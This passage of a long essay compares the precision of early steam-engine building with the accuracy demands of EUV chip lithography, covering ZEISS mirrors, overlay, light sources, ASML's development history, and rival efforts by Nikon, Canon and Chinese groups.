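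### Textiles are not steam engines

The county study is weakest on steam. Steam engines powered at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton spinning in 1800, when water still supplied about 70 per cent of Britain's industrial power and coal about 20 per cent. Until then, cotton spinning could have grown without John Wilkinson's boring mill.

Kelly and colleagues also tested metalworking, which was closer to engine building. The number of mechanics did not help explain the share of men working in it, but coal and a history of metalworking did. Staffordshire, Warwickshire and Worcestershire, which had worked metal since at least the sixteenth century, had more than three times the share of men in metalworking that their other characteristics would predict. Kelly and colleagues think these industries still relied on older skills in smelting and forging, which their measure does not capture. They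 may be right, but the statistical evidence for the importance of mechanics then comes only from textiles.

A count of mechanics also doesn't measure how accurately they worked. Skilled men and accurate machines can replace each other, as when the planing machine replaced 24 hours of filing. A county could build machinery with many good fitters and poor tools, or with fewer fitters and good tools. The county figures would look much the same whether accuracy was scarce or merely expensive.

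Views on the role of science also differ by industry. Ó Gráda (2016), in *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?*, observes that scholars who study textiles tend to credit artisans without scientific training, while those who study steam see a close link with science. Conclusions about one industry therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

For steam, the best evidence about skill still comes from individual engines. According to an account of 1744, Newcomen did not fully understand how to make his pump valves until he worked near Birmingham and had the help of its metalworkers. James Watt struggled for years with a shortage of good workmen. Many early Watt engines ran badly, most often because of poor castings. In 1791, sixteen years after Wilkinson began boring accurate cylinders, Matthew Boulton begged Rennie to lend him one man for nine days. Rennie refused because Danish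 and American recruiters had taken some of his best workmen.

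## The precision an EUV lithography machine needs

The builders of today's chip-printing machines publish accuracy figures, whereas historians have to infer the accuracy of old boring mills and lathes from letters, orders and a few surviving parts. Lithography prints a circuit pattern with light onto a silicon wafer, a thin disc with a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers of advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The Dutch company ASML builds the machines, and the German optics firm ZEISS makes the mirrors inside them. Most of the figures come from these two firms, which have a product to sell, although chip makers test each new machine before accepting it.

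### Printing one layer

The chip maker coats a 300-millimetre wafer with resist, a material that changes chemically when light hits it. The lithography machine then projects the image of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, onto a rectangle of the wafer up to 26 by 33 millimetres. It repeats this until the rectangles cover the wafer. A liquid developer washes away either the exposed or the unexposed resist, depending on the type of resist. Other machines etch the bare places or fill them with metal, and then the chip maker strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer.

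An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and only the finest need EUV light. The finest detail an ordinary EUV machine can print is about 13 nanometres wide. Migura (2019), in *Optics for EUV Lithography*, divides one rectangle into five trillion squares of that width.

### From tin droplet to wafer

The light comes from droplets of molten tin. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a generator fires the droplets, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a stronger pulse turns the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. This happens 50,000 times a second. A droplet moves its own width in about a third of a millionth of a second, so the laser has to fire at almost exactly the right moment. Each tin atom loses up to 13 electrons, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of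 light through an EUV scanner*. The plasma emits light at many wavelengths, including 13.5 nanometres.

The machine steers EUV light with mirrors because lenses don't work for it. As van Schoot, Lok and colleagues (2023) explain in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*, materials barely bend this light and all of them absorb some of it. Air would absorb it too, so pumps keep the light's path close to a vacuum.

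A plain polished surface would reflect almost none of the light at the angles the machine uses. The mirrors have more than 100 thin layers of silicon and molybdenum, according to ZEISS, and each boundary between layers reflects a little light. When a pair of layers is half a wavelength thick, about 6.75 nanometres, light from each deeper pair travels one whole wavelength further, so the reflections arrive in step and add up. Migura gives the permitted error in layer thickness as less than 0.2 per cent. For a pair of layers that is about 0.014 nanometres, much less than the width of an atom, so the figure must be an average over many atoms.

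A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light from the plasma. Four more mirrors, together called the illuminator, spread it evenly over the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with a pattern of absorbing material on top. Six projection mirrors then shrink the mask's image to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer.

*Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) gives this count of mirrors and estimates that each one absorbs more than 30 per cent of the light. If each reflects 67 per cent, then after four illuminator mirrors, the mask and six projection mirrors the share left is

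0.67^11 ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2 per cent.

The dark parts of the mask take away more.

### The resolution formula

The finest detail that the machine can print is

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA.

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures the range of angles over which the optics gather light. The factor k1 covers everything else, including how the light falls on the mask and how sharply the resist responds. k1 cannot go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure. Engineers state the result as the half-pitch, the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide.

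With k1 at 0.32, a machine with an NA of 0.33 prints lines of 0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 13 nanometres. The newer "High-NA" machines have an NA of 0.55 and print lines of about 8 nanometres. The best machines of the previous type use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, so at the same k1 they would print lines of about 46 nanometres.

The wavelength has stayed at 13.5 nanometres through every generation of EUV machine. *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) lists the k1 and resolution of each. Between the NXE:3100 and the NXE:3400, the finest lines shrank from 27 to 13 nanometres. The larger numerical aperture accounts for a factor of about 1.3 and the lower k1 for about 1.6, so the improvements in lighting, masks, resists and optics that lowered k1 contributed more than the larger aperture.

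The mirror errors in this table come from Migura, except the one in the last row, which comes from *How Optical Lithography Enables the Digital Age* (2026) by Thomas Stammler, the chief technology officer of ZEISS's chip-making division. A picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre.

| Machine | First delivery | NA | Finest lines (nm) | Shape error of mirrors (picometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Exposure Tool | 2003 | 0.30 | 20 | 350 |
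| Alpha Demo Tool | 2006 | 0.25 | 32 | 250 |
| NXE:3100 | 2010 | 0.25 | 27 | 140 |
| NXE:3300 and NXE:3400 | 2013 and 2017 | 0.33 | 18, then 13 | under 50 |
| EXE:5000 | 2023 | 0.55 | 8 | about 20 |

A larger numerical aperture (NA) widens the cones of light at the mask. Light has to reach the mask at a slant of about 6 degrees so that the reflected cone clears the incoming one. The NA divided by the shrinking factor sets each cone's half-angle at the mask. With fourfold shrinking, the half-angle is 4.7 degrees at an NA of 0.33, which fits, but 7.9 degrees at 0.55, which makes the cones overlap. ASML and ZEISS solved this by shrinking the image eightfold in one direction only, which cuts the half-angle to 3.9 degrees in that direction. Masks stayed the same size, so each exposure now covers only half the area, 26 by 16.5 millimetres.

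### Why the mirrors must be so true

A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path by twice the bump's height, because the light travels down to the surface and back. A common rule in optics is that an image stays close to ideal while the typical error in the path is below a fourteenth of the wavelength. For EUV light that is about 1 nanometre. Random errors on six mirrors add up to about 2.4 times the error of one, so the rule allows each mirror an error of

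1 ÷ (2 × 2.4) ≈ 0.2 nanometres, or 200 picometres.

ZEISS's mirrors are now several times better than that. Chip makers need more than a sharp image, because small errors in the mirrors also shift parts of the pattern sideways.

These figures are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average over the surface. The atoms in a silicon crystal are about 235 picometres apart, so nobody can make a surface flat to 20 picometres atom by atom. The 20-picometre figure describes the average height of patches that contain enormous numbers of atoms.

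The width of a fault in a mirror's surface matters as well as its height. *High NA EUV optics* (Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of fault. Wide errors in the overall shape distort the image, ripples a few millimetres across or less scatter light into places that should stay dark, and still finer roughness throws light out of the beam. Polishing away the roughness can spoil the overall shape, so makers have to control both at once. Wischmeier and colleagues measured ripples of 42 to 61 picometres at four places on a polished High-NA mirror.

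### Measuring and correcting a mirror

ZEISS grinds the glass, polishes it under computer control, measures it, and then repeats the polishing and measuring. The last corrections use a beam of ions, electrically charged atoms that knock material off the surface. The beam can only remove material, so the computer treats the lowest part of the surface as the target and directs the beam to stay longer wherever the surface is higher:

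time at a spot = height to remove ÷ removal rate.

An interferometer produces the map of heights. It splits a beam of light, reflects one part off the mirror and sends the other along a reference path. Where the two parts meet, they form bright and dark bands that show how far the mirror departs from its intended shape.

Suppose each pass removes 90 per cent of the error that the interferometer measures, and the interferometer has a fixed fault of 20 picometres. A mirror that starts with an error of 1,000 picometres has about 100 left after one pass and 22 after two. Every later pass leaves it at 20. The interferometer now detects no error, because the ion beam has cut the instrument's fault into the glass, as a lathe copies the faults of its lead screw.

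Averaging many readings reduces random errors but does not remove a fixed fault in the instrument. To find one, the engineers need a second kind of measurement, such as Troughton's comparison of one part of Maudslay's screw with another. They can rotate the mirror in the instrument, because the mirror's faults rotate with it and the instrument's do not. ZEISS also tests the finished optics with EUV light, which would expose faults that the interferometer had missed.

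*Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2018) gives the interferometer's repeatability as about 10 picometres and its reproducibility as about 20. Repeatability normally means how closely readings agree when nothing has changed, and reproducibility means how closely they agree after someone sets up the measurement again. The mirrors were then accurate to about 50 picometres, so the interferometer's reproducibility was only two or three times finer than the mirrors' error.

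No existing equipment could measure the mirrors for high-NA EUV lithography, which are about twice as large and ten times as heavy as earlier ones, so ZEISS developed a new measuring machine alongside the optics. ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV Lithography* describes a machine of about 150 tons inside a vacuum chamber five metres by ten. Each mirror takes about a year to make.

Air alone would make the measurement too inaccurate. Warming the air by a thousandth of a degree Celsius changes the path of light over a metre and back by about 2 nanometres. The interferometer would show this as a 1-nanometre bump, 50 times the error ZEISS now aims for. Stammler lists nearly twenty sources of error, including vibration, sound, drifting electronics and the handling of the mirror.

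### A steam cylinder and a mirror

A High-NA mirror is more than a metre wide and accurate to about 20 picometres, or one part in 50 billion, whereas John Wilkinson's cylinders were accurate to about one part in 1,000. Stammler calculates that if the mirror were as large as the city of Bonn, its average error would be less than 200 nanometres. He estimates that lithography mirrors are 100 times more demanding than the surfaces in any other optical instrument.

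The comparison with Wilkinson oversimplifies the progress. Matthew Boulton compared the error at the worst place in a cylinder with the thickness of a coin, while ZEISS quotes a measured average, and the error at the worst place on a mirror must be several times larger. Hemp packing could also make up for much of the error in a cylinder. A mirror can't be packed in this way, though engineers can cancel some shape errors by moving the mirrors slightly.

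Dividing the error by the size also hides how each object was made. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus with a telescope whose metal mirror, about six inches wide, he had polished by hand. Such a mirror has to be accurate to about 70 nanometres, or one part in two million, to give a sharp image. By this measure Herschel, a musician, was far ahead of the best ironworks in Britain. But opticians had an advantage over engine builders long before EUV lithography, because two surfaces rubbed together in every direction wear towards parts of a sphere without any guide. Herschel then needed only a slight change of shape.

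### Overlay

Overlay is how closely one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it. If a layer is too far to one side, a metal plug that should connect two wires will miss or touch the wrong wire, even if the lines are sharp.

ASML usually quotes "matched machine overlay", which compares what two machines print, because a chip maker may use different machines for different layers. Migura reports 1.2 nanometres for the NXE:3400B, measured at more than 22,000 points on six wafers after engineers had applied corrections. ASML's specification for that model was 1.5 nanometres, according to van Schoot and colleagues.

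The overlay specification has tightened with each model. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Intel's newest High-NA machine, the EXE:5200B, achieved 0.7 nanometres in acceptance tests. It gives 0.9 nanometres for the NXE:3800E and 1.1 for its predecessor, the NXE:3600D, both of which have a smaller aperture. Errors are larger on actual chips, about 1.7 nanometres for the NXE:3600D, partly because etching and heating distort the wafer between layers.

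Older overlay figures are hard to compare. *High-NA EUV lithography enabling Moore’s law in the next decade* (Kneer, Thuering and colleagues, 2017) gives an overlay of 7 nanometres for the 2013 machine and 3 nanometres for the NXE:3400B. The second figure is twice ASML's specification for the same machine, so it is probably based on a stricter definition.

Heat is one reason overlay is difficult. The NXE:3800E prints at a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre. Over a whole wafer that is about 21 joules, enough to warm the silicon by about a quarter of a degree Celsius if no heat escaped and the mask blocked no light. The wafer would then be about 180 nanometres wider, 200 times the permitted error. In practice the holder carries heat away, and the machine corrects for uniform expansion but can't fully correct for uneven warming during printing. Some infrared light from the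 laser also reaches the wafer and heats it, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024).

The mirrors also have to stay still. Kaumanns and colleagues report that their tilt is controlled to better than a tenth of a billionth of a radian, an angle that would span about 4 centimetres on the moon when measured from Earth. Tilting a mirror turns the reflected beam by twice as much, so if the mirror is a metre from the wafer, a tilt of this size moves the image by 0.2 nanometres, more than a quarter of the overlay Intel measured.

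### Moving the wafer

The wafer lies on a stage, a table that moves it under the optics. The light covers only a narrow strip at a time, which in a High-NA machine is 26 millimetres long and 1.6 millimetres wide, according to Wischmeier and colleagues. The wafer and the mask move through the light together, so the strip sweeps across the whole pattern.

The NXE:3800E can process 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. With 76 exposures on each wafer, it has about a fifth of a second for each. The wafer must move 33 millimetres in that time, an average of about 15 centimetres a second, and the mask must move four times as fast because its pattern is four times as large. The real speeds are higher because the stages also have to stop, step sideways and turn back between exposures. At 15 centimetres a second, the wafer moves 0.9 nanometres in six billionths of a second, so the two stages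 must be synchronised to within that time or better.

A point on the wafer takes about a hundredth of a second to cross a strip 1.6 millimetres wide, and the tin flashes about 500 times as it crosses. If the stage shakes during the crossing, the flashes land in slightly different places and blur the line.

High-NA machines need stages that accelerate faster. Each exposure covers half the usual length, so the wafer has to start and stop twice as often to maintain the same output. The mask also has to travel eight times as far as the wafer, instead of four times. van Schoot and colleagues say the wafer stage needs about twice the acceleration of earlier models and the mask stage about four times. ASML then also put the stronger wafer stage into the NXE:3800E.

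The stage also has to hold the wafer at the right height. The image stays sharp over a range of roughly the wavelength divided by the square of the NA, which is about 124 nanometres at an NA of 0.33 and 45 at 0.55. Unevenness in the wafer uses up part of that range. ASML's machines have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while printing another, as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* describes. The machine then uses the measurements to adjust its optics and stages for each wafer.

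In *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography*, Shintake (2025) of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology proposes keeping the wafer and mask still during the exposure, which he argues would guarantee better overlay. His machine, which nobody has built, would print 18-millimetre squares, a little over a third of the usual area.

### From the 1980s to 2019

In the early 1980s American researchers learned to make layered mirrors that reflected short-wavelength light well. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, used such mirrors to project an image and reported the result in 1986. He later recalled that his audience did not believe him. In 1988 researchers at Bell Laboratories and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States proposed similar systems, and by 1990 the Bell group had printed lines about 50 nanometres wide. The main idea and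 a working experiment existed about thirty years before the factory machine.

ZEISS held its first EUV workshop in November 1995. Two years later a group of chip makers led by Intel began paying American national laboratories to develop the technology. Migura reports that experts surveyed by Sematech, an American chip industry consortium, rated the optics a "Potential Showstopper" in November 1997 but had upgraded them to "Solution Anticipated" by August 2001.

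The small test machine of 2003 printed an area of only 0.6 by 0.2 millimetres. By 2005 ZEISS had made and coated all the mirrors for a machine that could print the full area, and ASML delivered the first of these machines in 2006. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* dates the start of cost-effective volume production to the second half of 2019, thirteen years later, and phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale that year.

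### What took the time

Mirrors were the main worry in the 1990s, but after 2006 the light source probably caused the longest delay. Mirror errors kept falling after 2006, from 250 picometres to under 50, but the mirrors already reflected 68.5 per cent of the light in ZEISS's 2005 tests, about as much as they do now. According to Migura, ZEISS found ways to get about three times as much light through the optics as a whole. Factories needed a far bigger gain, and the rest had to come from a stronger source.

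If 1.2 per cent of the light reaches the wafer, a 250-watt source delivers about 3 watts, and a dose of 21 joules takes about seven seconds. Around 2011 the sources gave roughly 10 watts. Even if the optics had already passed 1.2 per cent of the light, the same dose would have taken nearly three minutes, limiting a machine to about 20 wafers an hour, too few to pay for it. Sources reached about 250 watts in 2017. Getting there was partly a problem of accuracy, since the laser has to hit every droplet twice, but much of the difficulty was in producing enough power and keeping tin off the collector.

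Resists made the shortage of light worse. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193-nanometre light, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 3,400 photons fall on a square 13 nanometres wide. Stammler assumes that the resist absorbs 30 per cent of them, or about 1,000, and that number varies randomly by about 3 per cent from one square to the next. On a square 8 nanometres wide the variation is 5 per cent, and a chip maker has to use about 2.6 times as much light to bring it back to 3 per cent. Resist makers can reduce the share of light that goes unabsorbed, but some random variation will remain.

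A bump 3.4 nanometres high, a quarter of a wavelength, under the layers of a mask puts the reflected light half a wavelength out of step and can print as a fault. Mask makers had to find such bumps over an area as large as a postcard and often hid the ones they could not remove under the dark parts of the pattern.

Money was also an obstacle, though companies kept finding it. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC bought shares in ASML and helped fund its research, and the next year ASML bought Cymer, the firm that made its light sources. ZEISS says the whole effort took more than 25 years and billions of euros, with help from Germany and the European Union.

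Chip makers could put off buying EUV machines by splitting one pattern over several masks, which let them print ever finer layers with the older 193-nanometre light. TSMC began volume production of its first "7-nanometre" chips in 2018 without EUV. Like the collieries that kept their Newcomen engines, chip makers had a wasteful method that still worked. As the extra steps grew more expensive, they had more reason to buy EUV machines.

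High-NA machines are a better test of how much the need for accuracy slowed development, because they use much the same light source as the earlier EUV machines. Van Schoot and colleagues count five of the eight main parts as common to both. The optics and the machine that measures the mirrors had to be new. About ten years passed between the idea of the half-size exposure and the first image. Funding and constructing ZEISS's new buildings took some of that time, but accuracy probably accounts for more of the delay than it did for the first EUV machines.

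ASML reported in 2026 that Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines and was using them in volume production for selected layers of some processors. The resists still need work. *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*, from imec, the Belgian research centre that tests these processes, describes metal-oxide resists that print fine lines well but do not yet perform consistently enough.

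## Attempts to build EUV machines outside ASML

At the end of 2026, ASML is still the only company that sells EUV lithography machines, although most of the physics is public and its customers have shown since 2019 that the method works in a factory. This suggests that ideas are not the main obstacle. Two experienced Japanese firms gave up, and a large Chinese programme reportedly has a machine that makes EUV light but has not made chips.

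### Nikon and Canon

In the early 1990s Nikon and Canon together had about 80 per cent of the lithography market, according to 東川 in *半導体 R&D システムのオープン化*, a Japanese study of how chip research opened up to outside partners. Japan also led in the science, since Hiroo Kinoshita had projected his early EUV images there. ASML took first place in the market in 2002.

Both firms spent important years on other methods. Canon invested in X-ray proximity lithography, which shines X-rays through a mask held just above the wafer, and gave it up in 2001. Nikon backed electron projection lithography, which prints with a beam of electrons, until 2005, when it was clear that the machine would never print wafers fast enough. Both choices were defensible, since an American industry task force ranked both methods ahead of EUV in 1997, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*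 (2024). ASML also had an electron project, but dropped it early in 2001.

The US government also hurt the Japanese firms by refusing to let Intel's group license them the results of its EUV research at the national laboratories. ASML joined the group in 1999, after it promised to build an American factory and buy 55 per cent of the parts for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. The former head of Intel's group later wrote that excluding Japanese firms had prevented strong competition in EUV.

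The bar can't be the whole explanation. Japan's government funded its own EUV programme from 1998, and the two countries' researchers began sharing more results in 2001. In 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to commit the firm to EUV. By 2007 Nikon was reporting that it would ship its first two EUV machines, one of them to Intel.

The cost then grew beyond what Nikon would pay. In 2001 makers were quoting $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, and by 2010 ASML's cost $120 million. Canon, which had struggled with the technology, dropped out in 2009, and Nikon followed in 2011. ASML was also short of money, but the three chip makers that bought its shares in 2012 committed $6 billion, including $4 billion from Intel. Nikon had no backing on that scale, and the Japanese chip makers that had been its natural customers were in decline.

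Japanese engineers were not far behind on the light source, the part that delayed ASML longest. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives about 40 watts for the source that ASML's supplier Cymer showed in 2013, and 43 watts for one that the Japanese firm Gigaphoton showed early in 2014. The test conditions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that Nikon could have had a usable light source if it had kept developing EUV machines. It is unknown whether its mirrors would have been good enough.

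Nikon's older business has shrunk since the company left EUV. According to Tom's Hardware, Nikon shipped 11 machines using 193-nanometre light in the year to March 2024 and none in the first three quarters of its 2025 fiscal year. It is now trying to win customers back with lower prices.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The report, which appears in Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said the team finished the machine early in 2025, and that it produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

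By this account, the engineers first tried to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus. When that failed, they built one many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. The optics are the main weakness, because the researchers have struggled to obtain anything like ZEISS's mirrors. An institute in Changchun got the light into the machine's optical system, but one of the sources said the optics still needed a lot of refinement. Nobody has published how accurate the Chinese mirrors are.

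The sources also said that the team salvages parts from older ASML machines, buys other parts second-hand, and uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it knew of no such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. Reuters checked some of the background itself and found older ASML equipment for sale at Chinese auctions as recently as October 2025. It also found eight patents on EUV light sources from a team led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology.

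ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, rejects the idea that China has copied his machine. HotNews.ro's *Șeful celei mai valoroase companii din Europa* relays an interview in which he said that ASML knows where every EUV machine it has shipped is, that none is in China, and that its Chinese staff have no EUV training. These statements do not rule out the Reuters account, which described salvaged parts and retired engineers. Neither requires a complete machine or a trained employee in China. Fouquet also said the facts suggested little or no progress, which is harder to reconcile with a machine that already makes EUV light.

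Even if the prototype prints working chips by 2028, factory use may still be many years away. ASML delivered its first full-sized test machines in 2006, researchers in New York State made the first EUV test chips on one in 2008, and volume production began in 2019. If the Shenzhen machine of 2025 is at the stage ASML had reached in 2006, the same pace would give test chips in 2027 and volume production in 2038.

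*China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools* (Kyriasoglou and Engle, September 2026) quotes Frank Rohmund, the head of ZEISS's chip division, who called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" but said that China's progress was hard to quantify. Analysts at the bank UBS had just written that China needed at least a decade. ZEISS supplies ASML and opposes tighter export controls, so Rohmund has reasons to sound unworried. Chinese engineers might develop the machine faster than ASML did because they know that it can work, an advantage that Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, pointed out to Reuters.

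Chinese companies have said much less on the record. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign reporters in September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment but still made its advanced chips with older machines. He gave no timetable, according to *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

### Chinese light sources

More is publicly known about light sources, because start-ups want investors to see them. In the autumn of 2026 Langdao Silex, which grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed a light source at a Shanghai trade fair. It fires laser pulses at metal droplets, as ASML's does. The company claims more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running. It did not switch the light source on at the fair, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures.

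Tom's Hardware suspects that the company measured the 15 watts at the plasma, whereas ASML measures after some of the light has been lost at the collector mirror. The other specifications support this, because a 1,000-watt laser with a little over 2 per cent of its power converted into EUV light would produce about 20 watts at the plasma.

Even if all 15 watts got past the collector and the optics lost no more light than ASML's, a wafer would take almost two minutes to expose, compared with about seven seconds with a 250-watt source. Langdao's staff said that even this low-power source would need three to five years to reach volume production. ASML's suppliers took about six years to get from 10 watts to 250.

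A second start-up, EUVIC Optics, announced in November 2026 that it had raised about $7 million. According to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian news report, the firm says it built China's first engineering prototype of such a source. It plans to use solid-state lasers instead of carbon dioxide ones, mirrors made of many small pieces, and wider droplet nozzles that clog less easily. Its chief executive says the prototype is already good enough to inspect chips for defects and to develop resists, which are much easier than printing chips. The equipment maker SiCarrier has announced a different design, in which an electric discharge helps heat the plasma, but it showed no EUV machine at a Chinese chip fair in 2026.

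South Korean specialists are sceptical of these announcements. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, who thinks China may be trying to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results. Both motives are plausible, but they would exist whether the advance was real or exaggerated.

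### Printing one layer several times

Without EUV machines, Chinese factories print their finest layers with 193-nanometre light, which can't print evenly spaced lines narrower than about 36 nanometres in a single exposure. To make 20-nanometre lines, a factory can divide the pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line, so that the lines on each mask are far enough apart to print. The factory prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer with resist again, and prints the second set in the gaps.

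This makes overlay more important, because any sideways error in the second exposure narrows the gap on one side of a line and widens the gap on the other. If each exposure is typically 2 nanometres out of place, the gaps vary by about 2.8 nanometres, or 14 per cent of their width.

Another method avoids this problem. The factory prints widely spaced ridges, coats them with a thin film, then strips the film from the flat surfaces and removes the ridges. The film on the two sides of each ridge remains as two narrow lines. Their width depends on the thickness of the film, which factories can control very closely. But the method makes only regular stripes, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

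VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip needs nine EUV steps, or 34 steps with the older machines. At 220 wafers an hour, nine EUV exposures take about two and a half minutes of machine time per wafer. At 275 wafers an hour, a typical speed for the older type, 34 exposures take about seven and a half minutes, or three times as long. The extra coating and etching add more time. ASML has an interest in the comparison because it sells EUV machines, but it also sells the older ones.

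More steps also mean more chances to spoil a chip. If every step ruined half a per cent of the chips, for example, 96 per cent would survive nine steps and 84 per cent would survive 34. If every step ruined 1 per cent, 91 per cent would survive nine steps and 71 per cent would survive 34. Xataka's *ASML advierte* reports that SMIC, China's largest chip maker, loses a lot of speed and yield (the share of chips that work) by making its most advanced chips this way, but gives no figures.

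Huawei has looked for gains elsewhere, by stacking layers of logic in its newest phone processor to shorten the connections between them. The company predicts that by 2031 stacking will pack transistors as densely as a 1.4-nanometre process would, though this would not mean it could print such fine features.

China also wants to make its own older machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing 193-nanometre "immersion" machines, which print through a film of water, in 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at about five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. In November 2026, SMEE, a Shanghai firm founded in 2002, showed new machines that still use the older 365- and 248-nanometre light, according to *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических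 машин* (2026).

The most advanced of these Chinese machines, which the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng built and SMIC is testing, reportedly uses projection lenses from the German company ZEISS. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, for this claim. ZEISS says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, Chinese firms have not yet replaced foreign optics even for 193-nanometre lithography, which factories adopted about two decades before EUV.

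### Printing without ASML's method

X-ray proximity lithography failed because its masks were too hard to make, and IBM and NTT both abandoned it. The method prints the pattern at the same size as the mask, so the mask has to be as fine and as accurate as the chip. It also has to be a thin membrane so that the X-rays can get through. EUV optics shrink the image fourfold, so a 13-nanometre line on the chip is 52 nanometres wide on the mask, and an error in the line's position on the mask is only a quarter as large on the wafer.

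Investors have put more than $100 million into Substrate, a San Francisco start-up that plans to print chip patterns with X-rays from a particle accelerator, and they value it at more than $1 billion. The company says it can build a rival to ASML's machine, but no chip maker is known to be using Substrate's machines.

Nanoimprint lithography does not use light-based imaging. The machine presses a stamp into liquid resin on the wafer, hardens the resin and lifts the stamp away. Canon has worked on this method for more than a decade. According to Fortune (2024), Canon told the Financial Times that its machine costs far less and uses much less power than ASML's. Canon also claims that the method can already make 5-nanometre chips.

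Those claims leave out speed and defects. According to Bits&Chips (2025), a Canon machine processes about 25 wafers an hour, or 100 for a cluster, compared with 220 for ASML's NXE:3800E. The stamp touches every wafer and wears out. Like an X-ray mask, it carries the pattern at full size, so any roughness on it is copied onto the chip without being reduced. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks nanoimprint could in theory match or beat EUV but sees no clear way past its practical problems.

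A free-electron laser would replace only the tin source. It accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets that make them wiggle and give off light. A research machine in Hamburg produced light close to 13.5 nanometres this way in 2006, but its average power was far too low for a factory. A larger one might supply several printing machines at once and would put no tin on their mirrors, but a breakdown would stop all of them. No chip factory uses one yet. A printing machine lit by one would still need the same accurate projection mirrors, which the Shenzhen team reportedly lacks.

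### Why a known machine is hard to copy

Export controls are the simplest explanation for China's position, since without them its chip makers would buy from ASML. The controls also slow work on a substitute. Langdao's staff told the Taiwanese news outlet UDN (*陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*) that they make 90 per cent of their EUV light source in China, and that the rest is mainly key parts they have trouble importing. Chinese firms can make those parts too, but theirs are less stable.

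Fouquet argues that controls also push China to build its own machines. He asked Reuters how long someone cut off from food in a desert would take to plant a garden, according to Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*. ASML earned a third of its sales in China in 2025, so he has a strong interest in making that argument. The history partly supports him. The secret EUV project started around 2019, after the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018, but SMEE had already been building lithography machines for 16 years by then. Controls also can't explain why Nikon and Canon gave up.

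Cost was a major constraint for the Japanese firms but seems to be less of one for the Chinese state. Beijing has offered returning specialists signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, and the Reuters sources describe thousands of engineers at work. The start-ups have much less money. EUVIC's $7 million is about what ASML spends on research in half a day.

The network of suppliers is harder to buy. ASML makes only about 15 per cent of an EUV machine and relies on about 5,000 suppliers for the rest, many of which have worked with ASML for decades to improve their parts. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that a prototype alone achieves nothing, because thousands of vendors and customers have to advance together. Huawei now coordinates much of this work in China.

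Unwritten skill is another obstacle. The Reuters sources said that copying ASML's technology would have been nearly impossible without its former engineers. About 100 recent graduates in the project take apart and reassemble parts from lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. Boulton and Watt had a similar difficulty at Soho Foundry, where it took almost three years to get a large boring mill working even though they had a plan of Wilkinson's. A good part of ASML's lead probably consists of this kind of knowledge.

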